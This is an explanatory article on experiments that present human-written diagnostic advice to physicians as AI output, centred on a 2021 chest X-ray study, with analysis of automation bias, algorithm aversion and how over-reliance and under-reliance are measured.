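# Human advice labelled as AI: what such experiments show about physicians' reliance on inaccurate diagnostic advice

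## Why researchers tell physicians that human advice comes from AI

A diagnostic decision-support system is a program that proposes a diagnosis, or a list of findings, for a patient's case. In radiology, a physician might open a chest X-ray, read a line or two about the patient, and see the program's diagnosis beside the image. The physician then has to accept the proposal, amend it, or replace it with another diagnosis. Some of these programs match human experts at reading images, but they still make mistakes, and whether a mistake affects the patient depends partly on whether the physician catches it.

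Some researchers study physicians' reliance on inaccurate advice by deceiving them about its source. Human experts write the proposed diagnoses, some right and some deliberately wrong, and the experimenters tell physicians that an AI system produced them. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, did this with chest X-rays, telling some physicians that the advice came from an AI model and others that it came from a radiologist. Such mislabelled human advice is one form of simulated AI, in which experimenters script or choose the output of a pretended system.

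Experimenters could give physicians a real AI system and watch what happens. The case for labelling human advice as AI instead depends on a few distinctions between good and bad ways of using advice.

### Following advice and rejecting it

Reliance means letting advice determine one's decision. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers often measure with a questionnaire. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may trust a system highly merely because it agrees with them, and that others may have to rely on a system they distrust.

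Whether relying on advice helps a physician depends on whether the advice is correct. For example, a chest X-ray might show a pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, at the very top of the lung, where readers often miss disease. The correct advice would be that the patient has a pneumothorax, while incorrect advice might be that the patient has a lung nodule, because the shadows of overlapping ribs can look like one.

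| | Physician follows the advice | Physician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** ("pneumothorax") | Appropriate reliance: the patient gets the right diagnosis | Under-reliance: the physician's own answer is wrong, and the help goes to waste |
| **Advice is wrong** ("nodule") | Over-reliance, if the physician would or could have found the pneumothorax alone | Appropriate rejection: the physician avoids the proposed error |

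The condition on over-reliance matters because a physician who had no chance of finding the pneumothorax would have been wrong even without the wrong advice. Many experimenters drop the condition and count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Others tighten it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, reserves the term for people who first gave the right answer and then changed it. Under-reliance gets less attention, though it can do as much damage. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with possibly fatal results.

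Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on advice and how reliable the advice is. The two can match overall even if the person often misjudges which advice to follow. Suppose the advice is right on eight X-rays out of ten, and a physician follows it on eight. If the physician rejected the two wrong proposals, every decision about the advice was sound. But if the physician rejected two right proposals and accepted both wrong ones, four of the ten decisions were wrong, compared with two if the physician had followed the advice every time.

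### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers both omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output, as when a physician signs off on a reported nodule that is really a pair of ribs.

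Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation describe how people weigh advice according to where they think it came from. The usual source for the first term is Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Later writers used the term for any reluctance to use algorithms. In label experiments, it means giving the same advice less weight because it is said to come from an algorithm. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) uses the term in much the same way, for discounting guidance because of its origin rather than its content. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, named the opposite pattern, giving the same advice more weight when it is thought to come from an algorithm. They also noted that participants in the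 2015 experiments who had not seen the algorithm err chose it more often than a human forecast.

A source label is what participants hear about who or what produced the advice, and a label effect is the difference in their ratings or decisions when the same advice carries a different label. Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation predict opposite label effects. If physicians are averse to algorithms, they will follow a proposal less often under an AI label than under a colleague's name, and if they appreciate algorithms, they will follow it more often. Aversion would protect physicians from wrong advice but also keep them from benefiting from right advice, while appreciation would do the reverse.

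Earlier research does not settle whether to expect aversion to AI advice or appreciation of it. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) reports that most studies find aversion and some find appreciation. The results may differ because experimenters describe the human and the algorithm in different ways, which changes how competent each seems, an explanation that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) takes from earlier work. People's ratings of an advisor may also differ from their decisions within a single experiment. In two survey studies, the psychologist Bertram Malle and co-authors found that an AI's advice persuaded people as strongly as a human's did, although people approved of the AI advisor less and trusted it less.

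A physician can show automation bias and aversion to AI at the same time, so the two are not simply opposites. For example, a physician might accept wrong AI diagnoses far too readily, but accept a colleague's wrong diagnoses even more readily.

### One text under two labels

Suppose a hospital gave its physicians advice from a real AI system on some X-rays and from a real radiologist on others, and the physicians followed the radiologist more often. The radiologist may have been right more often or written more convincingly. The two may also have made different kinds of error. For example, a program might mark a shadow that no trained person would take for disease, and a physician would spot that mistake at once. The comparison confounds the source of the advice with its content. Both change together, so nobody can tell which one made the difference.

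The same problem affects older studies that compared a computer's recommendation with a doctor's. Logg and colleagues argue that people's choices between the two are hard to interpret because it is unclear how much weight a single expert deserves. They therefore gave everyone identical advice and changed only the label, so that any difference had to come from what participants inferred about the source. In *The Persuasive Power of Algorithmic and Crowdsourced Advice*, Gunaratne, Zalmanson and Nov (2018) separated the effects of the message and its attributed source by varying both in an online system for retirement saving.

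Medical experiments have a further reason to use advice written by people. To study wrong diagnoses, an experimenter needs ones that a physician could believe, for X-rays whose correct diagnosis experts have already settled. A radiologist can write these to order, including findings that seem to support them, while a real AI system may make its mistakes on cases that don't suit the experiment. The drawback is that the physicians respond to a belief about AI, not to the mistakes an actual AI system makes.

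Advice labelled as human is also a more natural comparison for AI advice than no advice at all. Physicians already ask colleagues for opinions, and Gaube and colleagues add that checking a proposed diagnosis is a different task from producing one from scratch. A physician with AI advice therefore differs from one working alone in the task as well as in the use of AI.

The human-labelled version also guards against the opposite mistake, which is to see people stick to their own opinion against an algorithm's and take ordinary stubbornness for algorithm aversion. People tend to discount anyone's advice. When they make a numerical estimate, see someone else's and then revise their own, they move on average only 30 to 35% of the way towards the other person's, according to the research that Logg and colleagues review.

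### What each comparison identifies

A complete experiment would have five conditions: no advice, correct advice labelled as human or as AI, and incorrect advice labelled as human or as AI. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| What physicians see | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No advice (the unaided baseline) | 70% |
| Right advice, human label | 90% |
| Right advice, AI label | 90% |
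| Wrong advice, human label | 45% |
| Wrong advice, AI label | 40% |

The label effect is the difference in physicians' accuracy when the same advice is labelled as coming from AI rather than from a human. For wrong advice, the effect is −5 percentage points (40 − 45), so believing that the advice came from AI made physicians slightly less accurate. For right advice, the effect is zero.

The content effect is the difference between results with right and wrong advice under the same label. Under the AI label, it is 90 − 40, or 50 points. A large content effect shows that the advice influenced physicians' decisions, but not how much harm the wrong advice did, because part of the difference comes from right advice helping them.

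The third comparison, between advice and no advice, gives the total effect, which shows how much the advice helped or harmed. Correct AI-labelled advice raised accuracy by 20 points and incorrect AI-labelled advice lowered it by 30. Together these make up the content effect of 50 points. An experiment that gives every physician advice on every case, as the chest X-ray study did, can estimate label and content effects but not total effects.

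The total effect of wrong AI-labelled advice itself has two parts:

(AI label − no advice) = (human label − no advice) + (AI label − human label)

In the invented figures, this is −30 = −25 + (−5). The −25 is the effect of wrong advice when physicians think a colleague wrote it. It reflects a general readiness to follow advice. A suggested diagnosis can act as an anchor, after which the physician looks for features that fit it. The −5 is the label effect, the only part due to believing that the advice came from AI.

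Without a human-labelled group, an experimenter can't tell how much of the 30-point loss is due to the AI label and how much to the wrong advice itself. If physicians had scored 70% with wrong advice labelled as a colleague's, the whole loss would be due to the AI label. If they had scored 40%, the same as with the AI label, none of it would be. If they had scored 30%, the AI label would have reduced the loss by 10 points, which would be algorithm aversion even though the experiment appeared to show automation bias.

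*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on computer alerts that warn of prescribing errors. Correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group working without it. The paper attributes the harm to automation bias. These comparisons show that wrong or missing alerts changed what people prescribed, but not whether a pharmacist who sent the same warnings, or who checked the prescription and said nothing, would have misled them just as badly. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found the same gap in research on social reactions to computers, where many studies had no human control group for comparison.

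The disagreement is partly about what "automation bias" means. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a 2023 review, describes it as favouring an automated system over one's own decisions or the advice of one's peers. To test the first comparison, an experimenter needs to know what participants would have decided alone. The second requires advice from peers, or at least advice that participants attribute to peers. A hospital that only wants to know how much damage a faulty program could do needs only the total effect of the program's advice. To choose a remedy, it also needs to know how much of that effect comes from the AI label. Warning physicians about the weaknesses of AI makes sense if the label causes the harm. If they would have followed the same advice from anyone, it may be more useful to have them read the X-ray before they see any advice.

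### Where the method comes from

Researchers used people to simulate machines before modern AI existed. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2015) traces the method to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested the idea of a self-service airline ticket kiosk by having a person simulate it. Kelley, who had used a hidden human to simulate a calendar program that understood typed English, named such experiments "Wizard of Oz" studies in 1983. The interest in advice came from psychology, where researchers had long studied how a "judge" uses the opinion of a human "advisor", according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

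By the 1990s, psychologists were labelling the same text as advice from either a human or an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules based on specialists' knowledge. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) found that their 84 participants thought expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers, even when the argument was the same. *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) examined the case that matters most in a clinic, where the user agrees with advice that is wrong.

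## The 2021 chest X-ray experiment: design and results

Gaube and colleagues tested how practising physicians respond to wrong advice. The team of psychologists, computer scientists and radiologists registered the experiment in advance, ran it online and published it in February 2021. It had all five conditions described above except the unaided baseline.

### The physicians and their task

The researchers recruited participants by emailing staff and residents at hospitals in the United States and Canada. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians, 80 from internal medicine and 47 from emergency medicine. These other physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists, so Gaube and colleagues classed them as non-task experts and the radiologists as task experts, and analysed the two groups separately. More than two thirds of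 each group were under 35, and the researchers acknowledge that less experienced physicians may rely on advice more.

Each physician worked through the same eight cases in random order. Each case consisted of a chest X-ray, a short clinical history and advice. The advice listed findings the advisor had supposedly seen in the image and gave a primary diagnosis. The physicians saw the advice from the start and did not have to give their own answer first. They could open the X-ray in a separate viewer with the usual zoom, brightness and contrast tools.

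Six questions appeared below each case. In four of them, physicians rated the advice on seven-point scales: how far they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the advisor, and whether they would consult it in future. The researchers averaged these four answers into a single quality rating. In another question, physicians could accept the proposed diagnosis, accept it with a slight modification, or reject it and type in an alternative. The last question was how confident they were in the diagnosis.

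The researchers entered participants in a raffle as compensation and told them to expect the study to take 10 to 15 minutes. That is less than two minutes a case, which is not much time to open each image in a separate viewer and search it properly.

### How the researchers made the advice

Three radiologists picked candidate cases from the open MIMIC Chest X-ray database. The team then worked with a senior radiologist to decide on eight X-rays and their clinical histories, findings and diagnoses. They wanted cases that resembled everyday practice but included some that exploit known weaknesses in how people read chest X-rays.

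Each X-ray had a correct and an incorrect version of the advice. For the incorrect version, the team supplied plausible but false findings that would support the wrong diagnosis. This made the advice harder to dismiss than a wrong diagnosis alone, because it described what physicians should see on the X-ray. Six more radiologists, with different levels of experience, then checked that both versions were plausible and that the cases suited physicians of varying skill.

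Each physician received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two, and the two were chosen at random for each physician. The same X-ray therefore came with accurate advice for some physicians and inaccurate advice for others, which let the researchers separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the image.

Gaube and colleagues made the advice accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two because they thought any system in actual use would be right more often than wrong. An advisor that errs in a quarter of its cases is still a poor one, and a physician who spotted both errors had reason to doubt it by the end.

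### CHEST-AI and Dr. S. Johnson

Some physicians read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, "a well-trained, deep-learning-based artificial intelligence (AI) model". The others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, "an experienced radiologist". Both groups read that the advisor's record of detecting and ruling out disease was "on par with experts in the field". Without that phrase, a preference for Dr. Johnson might have meant only that physicians assumed a radiologist would be more accurate than a program.

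Even so, the two groups were making slightly different comparisons. Dr. Johnson was a peer to the radiologists but a specialist in reading chest X-rays to the emergency physicians, who therefore had more reason to prefer Dr. Johnson's advice to the program's.

Each participant saw the same label on all eight cases. The researchers feared that participants who saw both labels would deliberately adjust their ratings to match their prior opinions of AI. Because this design compares different people, an apparent effect of the label could reflect a difference between the two groups of physicians. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups in the characteristics they had measured, such as experience and attitudes to AI.

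### What physicians thought of the advice

Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower on the seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI (p = 0.001). The gap was similar for right and wrong advice, and it persisted when the researchers allowed for the radiologists' attitudes to AI, knowledge of it, years of practice and other personal differences. Gaube and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Among the other physicians, the gap was 0.22 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.165).

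The ratings don't establish that expertise makes physicians more averse to AI. The gap was significant in one group and not in the other, but this can easily happen when two groups hardly differ. Here the two gaps differ by 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22 points (calculated from the published standard errors), so chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

The aversion was also mild. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same materials, reports that correct advice in the 2021 experiment received an average rating of 5.28 under the human label and 4.96 under the AI label, with both groups of physicians combined. The scale's midpoint is 4, so physicians thought fairly well of CHEST-AI when it was right.

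Radiologists were better than the other physicians at telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice. They rated inaccurate advice one point lower than accurate advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. The difference between the groups was statistically significant.

### What physicians decided

Diagnostic accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was right than on how it was labelled. Radiologists' accuracy was 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians' was 38 points higher. The researchers counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the physician proposed instead.

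Gaube and colleagues also report how many physicians accepted both wrong diagnoses and how many rejected both. The first two rows of the table follow from those figures and the gaps in accuracy.

| | Radiologists | Internal medicine and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | about 90% | about 75% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | about 50% | about 38% |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
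| Accepted one and rejected the other | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |

So radiologists, reading the kind of image they specialise in, accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. The other physicians accepted about 62%.

*Do as AI say* describes a general tendency to agree with advice, stronger among physicians with less task expertise. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' summary for a wider audience, also describes over-reliance as more pronounced in that group. The non-radiologists accepted more of the wrong diagnoses than the radiologists did, but they also rejected more of the right ones, about a quarter compared with a tenth. Over all eight cases, they agreed with the advice about 72% of the time, and radiologists about 80%. The non-radiologists were therefore worse at telling right advice from wrong, but not more inclined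 to agree with advice in general. Less skill at reading X-rays would be enough to explain that pattern.

The label did not significantly affect accuracy in either group (p = 0.18 for radiologists and p = 0.08 for the others). Radiologists who thought less of CHEST-AI's advice did not use it detectably better or worse. The label's effect was not significantly larger for wrong advice than for right advice.

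This does not show that the label has no effect. In both groups, the estimated odds of a correct diagnosis (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) differed between the labels by a factor of about 1.4. For radiologists, the 95% confidence interval implied by the published standard error runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.2. A factor of 2.2 would raise a physician's accuracy from 50% to 69%, which would matter a great deal in a hospital. The experiment supports only the claim that physicians accepted many wrong diagnoses under both labels, and that any label effect was too small for a study of this size to detect reliably.

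The recent study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* did find a difference when the source was real. Second readers checked a first reading made by either an AI system or a person. When the first reading was wrong, their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. However, the AI and the human readers made different mistakes, which may account for the difference. Gaube and colleagues avoided this confound by keeping the advice the same.

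### Who went wrong, and on which X-rays

Gaube and colleagues call physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical". Some susceptible physicians had fairly high overall scores, which is possible because anyone who accepted all eight proposals would have scored 75%. Eighteen radiologists and five other physicians made no mistakes.

The researchers take the spread as evidence that some physicians are consistently susceptible to wrong advice, but two wrong cases per person are too few to distinguish a susceptible physician from an unlucky one. If every radiologist had an independent 50% chance of catching each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would miss both and a quarter would catch both, which is close to the 27.5% and 28.3% that the researchers found. If the other physicians each had a 38% chance of catching each error, 39% would miss both and 14%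 would catch both. The actual figures were 41.7% and 17.3%.

Physicians may well differ in lasting ways, but these results would look much the same if they didn't. That may be why none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible. Radiologists who had more experience or identified more strongly with their profession did make more accurate diagnoses overall, but neither characteristic made a significant difference among the other physicians.

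Wrong advice lowered accuracy on all eight X-rays, but by varying amounts. Physicians did fairly well on Case 4 and fairly badly on Case 6, whichever advice they received. The researchers suggest that some physicians mistook overlapping ribs for a nodule in Case 6. When Gaube and colleagues reused the materials in 2023 with only correct advice, one case was again much harder than the rest, so the images themselves account for part of the difficulty.

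Cases 3 and 8 had large gaps between right and wrong advice. To diagnose them, a physician had to know that readers often miss disease behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. *Digital Tomosynthesis as a Problem-Solving Technique to Confirm or Exclude Pulmonary Lesions* lists both among the "hidden areas" of the chest X-ray, where other parts of the body obscure lesions. Such blind spots account for 7% of diagnostic errors in radiology, according to *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology*.

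Gaube and colleagues chose conditions typical of the areas where readers of chest X-rays commonly miss things. They mention a pneumothorax at the top of the lung, a broken rib and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm into the chest. All three appear in Radiopaedia's checklist of these areas, *Review areas on chest radiograph*. The researchers say the viewer's zoom and contrast tools should have revealed them.

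It makes sense that wrong advice would do the most harm here. An obvious pneumothorax would give physicians a diagnosis to weigh against the advisor's, but those who never look at the top of the lung have only the advisor's diagnosis and a list of findings that seem to support it. Some of these physicians might have missed the pneumothorax without any advice, though, so accepting the wrong diagnosis was not necessarily over-reliance in the strict sense.

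### The researchers' explanation

Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians may have anchored on the proposed diagnosis and looked for evidence to confirm it instead of examining the whole image. They point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, and can then discuss that advice. When a program shows its diagnosis at the outset, physicians can't look at the case first or discuss the advice with the program.

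This explanation is plausible, but the experiment recorded only the physicians' answers, not how they reached them. An emergency physician who was unsure about a shadow and believed the advisor performed as well as an expert might instead have sensibly deferred to it. The two explanations call for different remedies. Making physicians examine the image first could prevent anchoring, but it would do less for those who look carefully, remain unsure and defer. They need to know when the advisor is likely to be wrong.

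Carelessness is a third possible explanation. The physicians knew that their mistakes would not harm any patient, and the researchers concede that the online format may have led some to review the cases less carefully. They reply that some participants in both groups got every case right. This shows that careful physicians could do the task, but it doesn't show that most of the others were careful.

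The researchers were surprised that radiologists' lower opinion of the advice labelled as AI did not affect how much they relied on it. They suggest that the gap in ratings may have been too small to influence a diagnosis, that the ratings may not have reflected what radiologists really thought, or that radiologists may have given answers they considered socially acceptable.

A simpler possible reason is that two of the rating's four questions were about the advisor, asking how much the physician trusted it and how likely they were to consult it again. A radiologist could therefore accept the AI's diagnosis of a hiatus hernia and still rate the AI lower because they would rather consult Dr. Johnson next time. Whatever the reason, a hospital that surveyed its radiologists and found them sceptical of an AI system could wrongly assume that they would catch its mistakes.

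### The remedies they propose

Gaube and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce over-reliance but tested none of them. One is to train physicians, before they use a system on patients, with a library of test cases chosen to show what the system does well and where it fails. The results give some reason for this training to cover advice from people as well as AI, since the physicians also accepted many wrong diagnoses that they thought came from a colleague.

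Another proposal is for the system to show how confident it is in each diagnosis. The researchers base this partly on the physicians' own confidence, which was significantly lower when their diagnosis was wrong. A physician who already has doubts might reject wrong advice if the system also appears unsure. However, the wrong diagnoses include those of physicians who had rejected correct advice, so the confidence result does not apply only to physicians who followed wrong advice. Showing the system's confidence would also fail to help whenever the system was confident and wrong.

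The researchers also propose giving AI advice only when a physician asks for it. They expect physicians to rely on it less in that case, because people generally tend to discount advice. *Let us talk about mistakes* similarly advises radiologists to form their own impression before looking at the computer's findings.

Later evidence suggests that this could instead lead to under-reliance. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals made their own judgement before seeing AI advice, on tasks that included spinal X-rays and knee scans. The advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance and limited the benefit more. The cause may be the same tendency to discount advice, rather than the order of the steps. But Gaube herself has since come to see under-reliance as the greater danger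 in this field, and in 2024 she published *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* with Jussupow and colleagues.

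## What the accuracy scores measure, and what they leave out

The 2021 experiment cannot show whether physicians relied on advice too much or too little, because Gaube and colleagues did not collect what the physicians would have diagnosed alone. The accuracy scores also do not show whether a physician's own diagnosis was right.

### Agreement, scored as accuracy

Gaube and colleagues scored only whether physicians agreed with right diagnoses and rejected wrong ones. Agreeing "with a slight modification" counted as agreeing.

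If a patient had a pneumothorax and the advisor proposed a nodule, a physician who rejected the nodule and typed "pneumonia" would score a point, even though that diagnosis is also wrong. A physician who accepted the nodule but added that there might also be a small pneumothorax would score nothing. The radiologists' score of about 50% with wrong advice therefore means that they rejected about half of the wrong proposals. They may have diagnosed a much smaller share of the X-rays correctly. Physicians who disagreed had to type an alternative, so the researchers could have scored those answers too.

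The distinction disappears when a task has only two possible answers, because anyone who rejects the wrong one must give the right one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, participants overrode wrong AI advice, and so answered correctly, in 38 to 40% of trials.

Scoring agreement also makes the overall score depend on how much of the advice is wrong. The published figures imply that radiologists averaged about 80% over the eight cases and the other physicians about 66%, while accepting all the advice would have scored 75%. If half the advice had been wrong instead of a quarter, and the other physicians had responded to accurate and inaccurate advice as they did in the study, they would have scored about 57%, above the 50% for accepting all of it.

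### One hundred physicians and one X-ray

A group given no advice would help separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice, but the scoring rule would still make the two harder to separate.

Suppose that, without advice, 60 of 100 physicians would find the pneumothorax on the X-ray, 15 would report a nodule, and 25 would give another wrong diagnosis. An advisor then proposes the nodule, and 50 of the 100 accept. The table uses invented figures to show two ways this could happen. It assumes that physicians who reject the advice give the diagnosis they would have given alone.

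| Final diagnosis | No advice | Wrong advice, version A | Wrong advice, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (right) | 60 | 25 | 50 |
| Nodule (the advisor's error) | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Something else (also wrong) | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Score under the 2021 rule | | 50% | 50% |

Fifteen of the 50 who accepted the nodule would have reported it anyway, so the advice changed the diagnoses of the other 35. In version A, all 35 would have found the pneumothorax without the advice. In version B, only 10 would have, and the other 25 would have made a different wrong diagnosis. The advice therefore reduced the number of correct diagnoses by 35 in version A and by 10 in version B, yet both versions get the same score under the 2021 rule. Subtracting that score from the unaided 60% would give a loss of 10 points, which is right only for version B.

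If 90 of the 100 accepted the right diagnosis when the advisor proposed it, right advice would have helped 30 of them. The gap between right and wrong advice would be 40 points in both versions, as it was for the radiologists.

To measure the harm from wrong advice, experimenters need to know how many physicians would have been right without it, and measuring how many it persuaded requires knowing how many would have made the suggested error anyway. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* includes the second kind of comparison. Some physicians read written cases with a list of possible diagnoses from an AI system, and others read them without it. Those with the list gave the AI's diagnoses significantly more often. The comparison accounts for the fact that physicians sometimes reach the same diagnoses by themselves.

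Bernstein and colleagues included unaided readings in their 2023 study of simulated AI advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) shows how low an unaided baseline can be. In that experiment, 228 physicians each decided how to treat four to six complex cases, with AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. Without advice, they picked the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. If they had done equally badly with wrong advice, an experimenter who had no unaided decisions for comparison might have blamed the advice for errors that physicians were making anyway.

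### Four more physicians than chance

The share of "susceptible" physicians, who accepted both wrong diagnoses, was close to what would be expected by chance if all physicians in a group were equally likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

The expected numbers in the table come from the share of wrong diagnoses that each group accepted, 49.6% for radiologists and 62.2% for the others. For example, the expected number of radiologists accepting both wrong diagnoses is 0.496 × 0.496 × 138, or 34.

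| Response to the two wrong diagnoses | Radiologists: actual | Radiologists: expected by chance | Other physicians: actual | Other physicians: expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted both | 38 | 34 | 53 | 49 |
| Accepted one | 61 | 69 | 52 | 60 |
| Rejected both | 39 | 35 | 22 | 18 |

Each group contained only four more "susceptible" physicians than chance predicts. Even if all physicians were alike, the counts would differ from the expected numbers by at least this much about one time in six or seven. Pooling the groups strengthens the evidence slightly, to the edge of conventional significance (p ≈ 0.05).

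The calculation assumes that accepting one wrong diagnosis did not affect the response to the other, and that all the wrong diagnoses were equally convincing. The second assumption is false because the X-rays varied in difficulty, but this has little effect on the result. Each physician's two wrong diagnoses came from different X-rays, so a physician who received an especially convincing one was slightly less likely to receive another. Even if acceptance rates varied widely between X-rays, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the expected share of radiologists accepting both would fall only from about 25% to 24%.

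Some physicians may be slightly more prone than others to accept wrong advice. Radiologists who accepted one of the two wrong diagnoses they were given accepted the other 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who rejected one. For the other physicians, the figures were 67% and 54%. But some physicians may be worse at reading chest X-rays, which would produce the same pattern even if they were no more inclined than others to trust advice.

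A hospital that wanted to identify its susceptible physicians would need a much longer test. If the tendency is as weak as these figures suggest, the test would need about 30 wrong diagnoses per physician to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common standard for tests of individuals. If a quarter of the advice were wrong, each physician would have to read about 120 X-rays. Gaube and colleagues used eight because they feared that too few physicians would finish a longer study.

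### How large a label effect the experiment could have missed

As the previous section showed, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis under one label could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.2 times their odds under the other. This multiple is the odds ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the label makes no difference.

For the other physicians, the published coefficient of 0.31 and standard error of 0.18 give a 95% confidence interval of exp(0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.18), or about 0.96 to 1.94, which only just includes 1.

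It is unclear which label these results favour, because Gaube and colleagues do not state in the article how they coded the label. Wrong advice lowered both the ratings and the accuracy scores, yet the coefficient for the advice's accuracy is negative in one analysis and positive in the other. The coding may therefore differ between the two analyses, so readers cannot infer the direction of the label's effect on decisions from its direction on ratings.

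The intervals also probably describe the label's effect only when the advice was correct. The model has a separate term for how much that effect differs between correct and incorrect advice, and in such a model the main label coefficient usually applies to only one of the two. Physicians saw three times as many correct proposals as incorrect ones, so their responses to correct advice give a more precise estimate. For the non-radiologists, the standard error would be about 0.17 from correct advice alone and about 0.26 from incorrect advice alone. The published figure is 0.18, which suggests that the coefficient applies to correct advice.

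If that reading is correct, adding the separate term gives the label effect for wrong advice, the effect that matters most here. The odds ratio is then about 1.0 for radiologists (interval roughly 0.6 to 1.7) and about 0.8 for the other physicians (roughly 0.5 to 1.3). The best guess is that the label made almost no difference to how many wrong diagnoses radiologists accepted, but the data are also compatible with a difference of 12 percentage points in either direction.

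To show that the labels are practically equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Narrowing the uncertainty for radiologists from 12 points to 5 would take around 800 radiologists, nearly six times as many. Fewer would be needed if each assessed more wrong diagnoses.

### Comparing the final answer with the physician's own

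*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that avoid the problem in the pneumothorax example. People first answer alone, then see the advice and give a final answer. The measures use only cases where following the advice would change whether the answer is right.

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of a person's own wrong answers that they correct after receiving right advice.
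- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of a person's own right answers that they keep after receiving wrong advice.

In the pneumothorax example, 60 physicians were right before they saw the wrong advice. In version A, 25 of them kept their answer, a relative self-reliance of 42%, and in version B, 50 did, which is 83%. The 2021 scoring rule would give both versions the same score.

Both measures are necessary because a physician who ignores all advice has perfect self-reliance and no AI reliance. Two dermatology studies found very different combinations of the two. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues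 (2026) gave 46 physicians multiple-choice questions along with answers from a language model that cited its sources.

| | Own wrong answers corrected after right advice | Own right answers kept after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 10.0% (139 of 1,384) | 85.6% (487 of 569) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 64.3% (110 of 171) | 64.6% (31 of 48) |

The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues mostly stuck to their answers, whether these were right or wrong. They corrected 139 answers after receiving right advice and changed 82 right answers to wrong ones after receiving wrong advice. The net gain was 57 out of 5,352 decisions, which matches the reported average improvement of 1%. The gain was this small partly because the dermatologists left 1,245 of their errors uncorrected despite receiving the right answer, so it does not show that the advice was useless.

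The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues gained much more, going from 70.8% to 82.6% correct, but they also gave up right answers more readily. This last finding is imprecise because it is based on only 48 decisions, and the confidence interval for relative self-reliance runs from 51% to 78%. A good advisor makes few mistakes, so measuring how people respond to those mistakes takes many cases or, as in the 2021 experiment, deliberately wrong advice.

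Neither measure counts cases in which the physician and the advice are both wrong, so relative self-reliance leaves out the 25 physicians in version B who moved from some other wrong diagnosis to the nodule. That makes sense if the aim is to count how often wrong advice leads physicians to abandon a correct diagnosis, but less so if one error is worse for the patient than the other. For example, a mistaken diagnosis of a nodule might lead to a needless biopsy, while one of pneumonia might lead only to antibiotics.

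In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 10 of the 22 experiments used these measures. Another 10 used an older approach that doesn't account for what the person would have answered alone, and the 2021 scores fit that approach.

### Following advice too often, or in the wrong cases

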